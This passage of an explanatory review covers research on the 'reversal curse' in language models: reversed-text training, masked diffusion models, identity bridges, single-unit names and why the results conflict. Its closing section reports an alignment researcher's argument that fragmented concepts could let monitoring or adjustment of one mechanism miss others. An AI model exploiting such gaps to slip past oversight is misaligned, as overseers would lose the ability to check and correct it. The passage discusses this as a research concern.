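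None of the methods could recover a name from a birth date alone. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other attributes, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together, and a question that gives only one attribute is too different. This closely fits the training explanation, since even a model trained on reversed text learned the particular prediction it had practiced.

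The gains were smaller with real facts. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters and asked them about celebrities and their parents. Their most successful version reversed the order of all the words in most of the extra text and kept names whole in 5% of it. Given a parent's name and ten attempts, it named the celebrity 10.4% of the time. A standard model trained with the same amount of computation scored 3.9%, and one trained on the same text without reversed copies scored 3.2%. Models this small learn few of the facts in either direction, which keeps all the scores low.

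The commenter who suggested reversed text had doubted that it would have much of a downside, and these results only partly support that view. On the easier question, naming the parent at the first attempt, the reverse-trained model scored 0.8%. The standard model scored 0.4% when trained on the same text, but 1.6% when trained with the same amount of computation. Reversed copies therefore seem most useful when a developer is short of text, because a developer with more text could use the same computation to train on that instead.

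### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models also use masked training. In each training example, every token has the same chance of being hidden, and that chance varies between examples from almost 0% to almost 100%. The model learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on either side. To generate text, it starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several steps, rather than from left to right.

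*Large Language Diffusion Models*, the paper with the test on Chinese poems, introduced a model of this kind, LLaDA, which did better than GPT-4o at supplying the preceding line. The two models differ in far more than their training objective, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison within GLM. But Jeon and colleagues cite several other papers that also found a weaker reversal curse in masked models, including some in controlled settings.

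The usual explanation for why masked training helps is that it hides A in "A is B" and so teaches the model to predict A from B. Jeon and colleagues argue that this is incomplete. Masked training can turn "Power is Knowledge" into "[blank] is Knowledge", where the model has to predict the first word from the third. The reverse question is "Knowledge is [blank]", where it has to predict the third word from the first. A model could in principle learn to do one without the other, so the explanation also has to say why training on the masked sentence helps the model answer the reverse question.

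They look for the connection in a masked diffusion model with one layer. When such a model fills in a blank, it combines information from the other positions, and its attention weights determine how much each position contributes. Suppose the blank is at position *i* and the token B is at position *j*. B then adds the following amount to the score for A, which the model later converts into a probability:

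*α*<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> × *Y*<sub>*A*,*B*</sub>

The attention weight *α*<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> depends on where the blank and B are. The stored evidence *Y*<sub>*A*,*B*</sub>, which is how strongly B supports A as the answer, is the same wherever the blank and B appear. This separation holds for models with relative position encodings, in which the distance between two tokens affects attention but not the information that attention passes on. Most current language models use one such encoding, RoPE. With older encodings that add a position to each token's representation, the evidence would also vary with position.

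Jeon and colleagues prove that a training step on "[blank] is B" increases *Y*<sub>*A*,*B*</sub> and decreases the stored evidence from B for every other token. The attention from the blank to B affects the size of these changes but not their direction. The reverse question "B is [blank]" uses the same *Y*<sub>*A*,*B*</sub>, so the evidence needed to answer it is already stored.

The model also has to pay attention to B in the new position. It calculates attention weights from attention scores, so they compare B's score when B is a certain distance after the blank with its score when B is the same distance before it. They prove that, under RoPE, the two scores have a positive expected correlation, which is at least 0.337 for distances of up to 50 tokens and common model dimensions.

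The proof relies on a statistical assumption about how the vectors behind the scores vary, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established it for practical models. Even a strong correlation would not guarantee a correct answer, because other tokens in the prompt compete for attention.

Their last theorem shows that the part of a small update that changes the stored evidence reduces the loss on the reverse question as well as on the forward example. The theorem leaves out changes to the attention weights, which an update can also make.

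In the toy table from earlier, hiding A in "A B" and training the model to predict it from B would raise P(A | B) from 0.25 to 0.48 in one step. The table has no positions, so the improvement would apply in any order. A transformer does have positions, but Jeon and colleagues explain how it could still get a similar benefit. Their theory therefore extends the training explanation more than it contradicts it. The objective determines which association the model strengthens, but whether the model can then use that association in a different order depends on the architecture.

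BICO may benefit from something similar. It treats a word two places ahead like a word two places behind, so B has the same relative position to the blank in "[blank] is B" and "B is [blank]".

The evidence from trained models is less direct than the proofs. In one-layer models, Jeon and colleagues found the predicted correlation in attention, and training on forward examples alone made correct reverse answers more probable. Changing the position encoding changed the amount of transfer as they expected. They also report patterns consistent with the theory in two large models, LLaDA and Dream. Those models have many layers, which could connect the two directions in other ways, so the patterns do not establish that the one-layer mechanism is responsible.

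### Whether this counts as a solution

In the forum discussion, one commenter agreed that reversed text would work but called it "side-stepping" the interesting problem, the failure to generalize. One of the paper's authors similarly explained that they had been looking for a model that could infer the reverse without seeing any documents in which B came before A, not for a practical way around the curse.

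Reversed text clearly fails that test because it puts B before A. Masked training is harder to classify. It leaves the documents in their original order, so it could count as a counterexample by the author's definition. But it also trains the model directly to predict A from B, and *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* reports that reversal accuracy depends on this kind of training. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* treats both methods as workarounds and presents its own design as the first to break the curse without them.

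Despite this objection, the GLM results are still evidence that next-token training matters, because changing the objective alone had a large effect. But the objection limits what the remedies can show about Marcus's argument, since a model that succeeds only after practice in the reverse direction may still lack a general rule of symmetry. Both explanations could be right. Next-token training may fail to teach the reverse direction, and the model may have no rule that would make up for it.

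The commenter who suggested training on reversed text denied that it would be cheating. Calling it cheating assumes that people learn facts in both directions without any equivalent of reversed training, and the commenter pointed out that nobody knows whether they do. A brain could hold an experience in memory and practise predicting any part of it from any other.

This is a fair answer to the claim that reversed training must be unlike human learning, but the commenter offers only a possibility, not evidence that the two are alike. Even if people rehearse facts in both orders, as one of the paper's authors guessed, they do it on their own after encountering a fact once, whereas Golovneva and colleagues had to prepare the reversed text for their models.

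## Whether models can learn the rule or only store each fact twice

Reversed text and masked training both train a model on the reverse direction. They don't settle whether a network can learn reversal as a rule and apply it to a fact that appears in only one order in its training data, or whether training has to supply both directions of every fact. If ordinary networks can learn the rule from examples, Marcus underestimated them. Otherwise, these methods only add the missing direction one fact at a time.

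Researchers can test whether a model learns the rule by training it on many facts in both orders and a few in the forward order only, then asking about those few in reverse. The facts in both orders give the model a chance to learn that "A is B" implies "B is A". Berglund and colleagues included 30 such facts, which did not help. Later experiments included thousands.

### Evidence for separate storage

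In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry ran this test with a tiny artificial language. It has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with a reverse relation, and every fact is three tokens long, such as "A > B". The training data contained all 40,000 possible sentences except the reverse versions of 200 test facts. A transformer trained from scratch on next-token prediction scored close to 0% on those 200 missing sentences, although it had seen the other 19,800 facts in both directions.

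Two forms of masked training did much better. One trains a BERT-style model to fill in blanks. The other keeps an ordinary autoregressive model but puts a copy of the fact with a blank before the full fact, as in "[blank] > B, A > B". The model learns to predict the full fact, so it has to produce A when it can see only the relation and B.

The researchers then repeated the training without ever blanking out the source. The examples still included "A > [blank]" and "A [blank] B", but not "[blank] > B". Reversal accuracy fell to zero:

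| Test facts | BERT-style model | Autoregressive model with blanks | Either model, source never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial language | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of invented things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last two rows, the BERT-style model has 340 million parameters and the autoregressive one, Google's Gemma 3, has 4 billion, so the gap between them may not come from the training method. The zeros are easier to interpret. Even without "[blank] > B", the autoregressive model had to produce A at the start of each full fact, but it could copy A from the version with the blank. Reversal seems to require practice at producing A when A does not appear earlier in the text.

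The successful models had learned more than that A and B go together. Given "B > [blank]", where A would make a false statement, they never answered A. Learning also depended closely on what the model was trained to predict. A BERT-style model trained with B always visible, and so never trained to predict it, could not complete even the forward question "A > [blank]". This resembles Marcus's observation that training one output of a network does nothing for the others.

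Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that the successful models store a fact and its reverse in one shared form. For 20 facts, they recorded each model's internal activity at the point where it gives its answer. In both models, the activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse, and in the BERT-style model the reverse was about as far away as an unrelated fact. Some distance is expected because a fact and its reverse have different answers, but unrelated facts also have different answers.

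A model could also store the two directions separately but still have a consistent way of getting from one to the other. To check, the researchers subtracted the model's activity for each reverse fact from its activity for the forward fact, and did the same with pairs of facts that were not reversals. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. The probe did no better than chance for the autoregressive model when the facts in the non-reversal pairs were unrelated. For the BERT-style model, it failed mainly when the facts in those pairs had the same source.

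These results are consistent with a model storing each fact twice. But the probe can detect only linear patterns, and the researchers acknowledge that a systematic nonlinear mapping could exist. They also acknowledge that the BERT-style model arguably generalizes in its behaviour, regardless of how it stores the facts.

### Multiple-choice questions

A model that stores only one direction might still pass a multiple-choice test in reverse, a possibility that also complicated the results of Calderon and colleagues. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and tested them with open questions and with four options, where guessing would score 25%. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the results when the question gave the description and asked for the name were:

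| Order in training | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description, then name | 86.1% | 31.4% |

The open scores measure how many words of the correct answer appear in the model's response. The second row is stranger, because the model could usually produce the name unaided but did little better than chance at picking it from a list.

Lin and colleagues explain both rows by the models' tendency to recall facts starting from names. When they told models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began that fact with a name, even when the question gave a description. This works if training put names first, because a model can recall the description that followed each name in the options and pick the name whose description matches the question. It fails if training put descriptions first, because starting from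 a name then doesn't retrieve the description.

The researchers take the 78.3% as evidence that the model understands that A and B are equivalent. This is doubtful, because their own explanation requires only forward lookups.

### Names as single units

The strongest evidence that models can learn the rule comes from *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, by Wang and Sun. They found that a standard transformer can learn reversal when each entity is a single learned unit instead of a name made of several tokens.

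They measured this with the mean reciprocal rank. For each question, the model ranks the possible answers by probability, and it scores 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The mean over all questions ranged from 0.81 to 0.975. A question scores at most 1/2 when the right answer is not first, so a mean of 0.81 implies that the right answer came first at least 62% of the time, and 0.975 implies at least 95%. With two-token names, reversal accuracy was 0.0%.

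Wang and Sun propose two causes for the failure on ordinary names. The first is inconsistency, meaning that a transformer represents an entity differently when it reads the name than when it is about to produce it. Training on "A is B" connects A as input to B as output, but answering the reverse question requires a connection from B as input to A as output. Nanda had similarly described recognizing and producing a name as separate processes. The second cause is entanglement, meaning that the representations of different entities overlap, so an update meant for one entity disturbs others.

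One proposed remedy is a model that predicts the internal representation of the next entity rather than its tokens, a design known as a joint-embedding predictive architecture. An entity then has the same kind of representation whether the model reads it or predicts it. Adding memory layers that keep entities separate improved the results further. However, someone has to specify which stretches of text stand for an entity, whereas an ordinary language model has to learn this itself.

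Giving each entity its own unit does not give a network a rule for reversing facts. Hinton's family network had one unit per person, and it could not reverse a fact about someone outside its training data. Wang and Sun's transformers also had ready-made units for entities. Marcus could point out that these units bring the transformers closer to the symbol systems he recommends, but the transformers still had to learn reversal from examples.

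### The identity bridge

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, by Ma, Huang and colleagues, describes a way to get reversal from next-token training without putting any reversed facts in the data. It adds sentences that are true by definition, which the researchers call an identity bridge. For a married couple, Alice and Bob, the training data consist of three kinds of line:

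| Purpose | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The fact, repeated six times | The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob |
| Bridge for Alice | The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice |
| Bridge for Bob | The name of Bob is? | Bob |
| Test only | The wife of Bob is? | Alice |

Pengxiao Lin, Chen and Xu introduced identity bridges in 2025 to help models combine two facts. Ma and colleagues adapted the idea to reversal and proved that a plainer bridge, "The name of Alice is Alice", lets a one-layer transformer reverse facts. A small table of weights shows why it might help. The forward fact requires a positive weight from Alice to Bob, and the bridge requires one from each name to itself. Suppose that all three are 1. No training line concerns the weight from Bob to Alice, *x*:

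| Input | Output Alice | Output Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | *x* | 1 |

Under the conditions of the proof, gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a table's size that is lower when the rows are multiples of each other. The norm is √5, or about 2.24, when *x* = 0, but falls to 2 when *x* = 1, which makes both rows the same. Training therefore favours filling in the reverse fact. Without the bridge, only the weight from Alice to Bob has to be 1, and the norm is 1 + |*x*|, which is smallest when *x* = 0.

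The full proof covers any number of couples. After training on forward facts alone, all the wives' names tie as answers to "The wife of Bob is?", but with the bridge, Alice ranks first. The relation determines whether the model answers Alice or Bob, because the proof sets the vector for "wife" to the opposite of the vector for "husband". The proof also gives each name the same vector as an input and as an answer. A real model would have to learn both properties, and Wang and Sun argue that transformers fail to learn the second.

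When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the plain bridge, the model never learned to reverse facts. With the reworded bridge shown above, reversal accuracy rose from 0% with forward facts alone to about 50%, for both married couples and parent-child pairs.

Name length had a large effect on accuracy, which was close to 100% when the names were one-token numbers such as 34 but only 10% for three-token names such as Catalina. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, also mattered. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.30 increased accuracy from 12% to 55%, but at 0.45 accuracy fell to 33%. Because weight decay favours a small nuclear norm, this gives some support to the explanation from the one-layer model.

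Some of the failures occurred because the model copied the name in the question. Copying correctly answers "The wife of Alice's husband is?" but gives the wrong answer, "Bob", to "The wife of Bob is?". The model learned to copy within a few training steps, mostly stopped within the first 200, and then slowly relearned it.

The method may not really avoid training in reverse. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Coda-Forno and colleagues discuss this, but "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" seems to already train the model to predict the source. Alice's husband is Bob, so the line is the reverse fact with a description in place of Bob's name. The other two lines give "Alice's husband" and "Bob" the same answer, which encourages the model to represent them alike. If it does, what the model learns from the description could carry over to the name.

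This would still be more impressive generalization than learning from reversed text, because the model has to connect the description with Bob by itself. The inference is also uncertain, since Alice's name is visible in the question and the model could learn the line by copying. A run with the other two lines but without this one would help settle this, but Ma and colleagues do not report one. Every couple in the test also had its own bridge, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn the rule from some couples and apply it to a couple it knows only from the forward fact.

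### Separating the rule from the word order

A reverse question can be hard for two reasons: the model may not know that "father" implies "son", or it may be unable to recall the names in the other order. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, come closest to separating them. (The lead author is Yihua Zhu. Hanlin Zhu led the earlier analysis of weight asymmetry and also worked on the identity bridge.)

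One study trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on thousands of small groups of invented people. For most groups, the training text included both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For 500 test groups, it included only "A is the father of B". To answer "Who is the son of A?", the model must connect "father" with "son", but A still comes before B, as in the training text. "Who is the father of B?" uses the original relation but reverses the order of the names.

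Models trained on 2,000 groups answered more than 95% of the questions that kept the order, but did far worse when the order changed. The same gap appeared for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse for a model to misunderstand. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models fail because of word order, not because they don't know what the relations mean.

The researchers also tested whether the models had learned the general rule by giving them prompts about new people, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". Models trained on 2,000 groups scored near 0%, but those trained on 10,000 groups, with ten versions of each group's text, scored at least 95%. A pretrained GPT-2 model improved from 38% after 30,000 groups to 99% after 50,000. These results show that an ordinary network can learn something like the rule from examples and apply it to unfamiliar names.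 The researchers caution that the prompts contain few names, so simple matching might be enough to answer them.

The contrast at 2,000 groups raises a doubt about the main result. A model that understood how "father" relates to "son" should have handled both the prompts and the stored facts. The models tested may have learned only to answer with a person whose name follows A in the text. That would often work, because each test group has just five facts and some of them are about jobs. The experiment is good evidence that order matters, but weaker evidence that the models applied a rule to what they had stored.

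### Why the results conflict

The experiments disagree most sharply about names that are single units:

| Experiment | Names | Extra training for the tested facts | Result in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coda-Forno and colleagues, next-token training | One token | None | Near 0% |
| Wang and Sun, standard transformer | One learned unit | None | Mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.975 |
| Wang and Sun, standard transformer | Two tokens | None | 0.0% |
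| Ma and colleagues | One token | Identity bridge | Near 100% |
| Ma and colleagues | Three tokens | Identity bridge | About 10% |

The different measures cannot explain the conflict between the first two rows, since even a score of 0.81 means the right answer came first most of the time. Name length cannot explain it either, since each entity was a single unit in both experiments.

Several other differences might matter. Coda-Forno and colleagues surrounded their facts with up to five random tokens on each side, which could make a clean rule harder to find. The amount of training could also matter, since one set of models in Zhu and colleagues' tests with new names went from failure to near-perfect accuracy at around the 20th pass through the data. A shorter run would have missed the change. Weight decay made a large difference to the identity bridge and might do so here. None of these papers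 varies the factors one at a time to find which is responsible.

Name length is the best-supported factor, because both Wang and Sun's transformers and the identity bridge did worse with longer names. But Ma and colleagues' one-token names were numbers, so they differed from the other names in more than length. Most real names have several tokens, so the successes with single units may be weak evidence about language models in ordinary use.

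### Fragmented concepts and alignment

How models store facts also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In a comment on the forum post by Berglund and colleagues, the alignment researcher Leo Gao suggested that a model's general concepts might be as fragmented as its facts. A model that appears to have a concept of truth might have one mechanism for text that makes an incorrect claim and another for text in which someone has selected the wrong answer. Similarly, a model that appears to have a concept of human happiness might have separate mechanisms for cheerful text, descriptions of happy people, and actions that would make people happy.

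Gao compared this to denormalized data. A database can store a family's address once and point each member's record to it, or it can copy the address into every record. If the address is copied, correcting one copy leaves the others wrong. If a model holds truth in several unconnected places, a method that monitors or adjusts one of them could miss the rest.

Gao also warned that some alignment methods might work only because current models are fragmented, and that these methods could fail on a future model with more unified concepts. For example, training a model to behave inconsistently in a few situations may be fairly easy when it stores the relevant facts separately for each situation, and harder when it does not.

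The evidence for separate storage supports this argument only indirectly, because it concerns facts about particular entities, many of which appear in the training data in only one order. Truth and happiness come up in many kinds of text, both in the input a model processes and in the text it has to produce, so training has many more chances to connect the parts of these concepts. Experiments on reversed facts cannot show whether it does.
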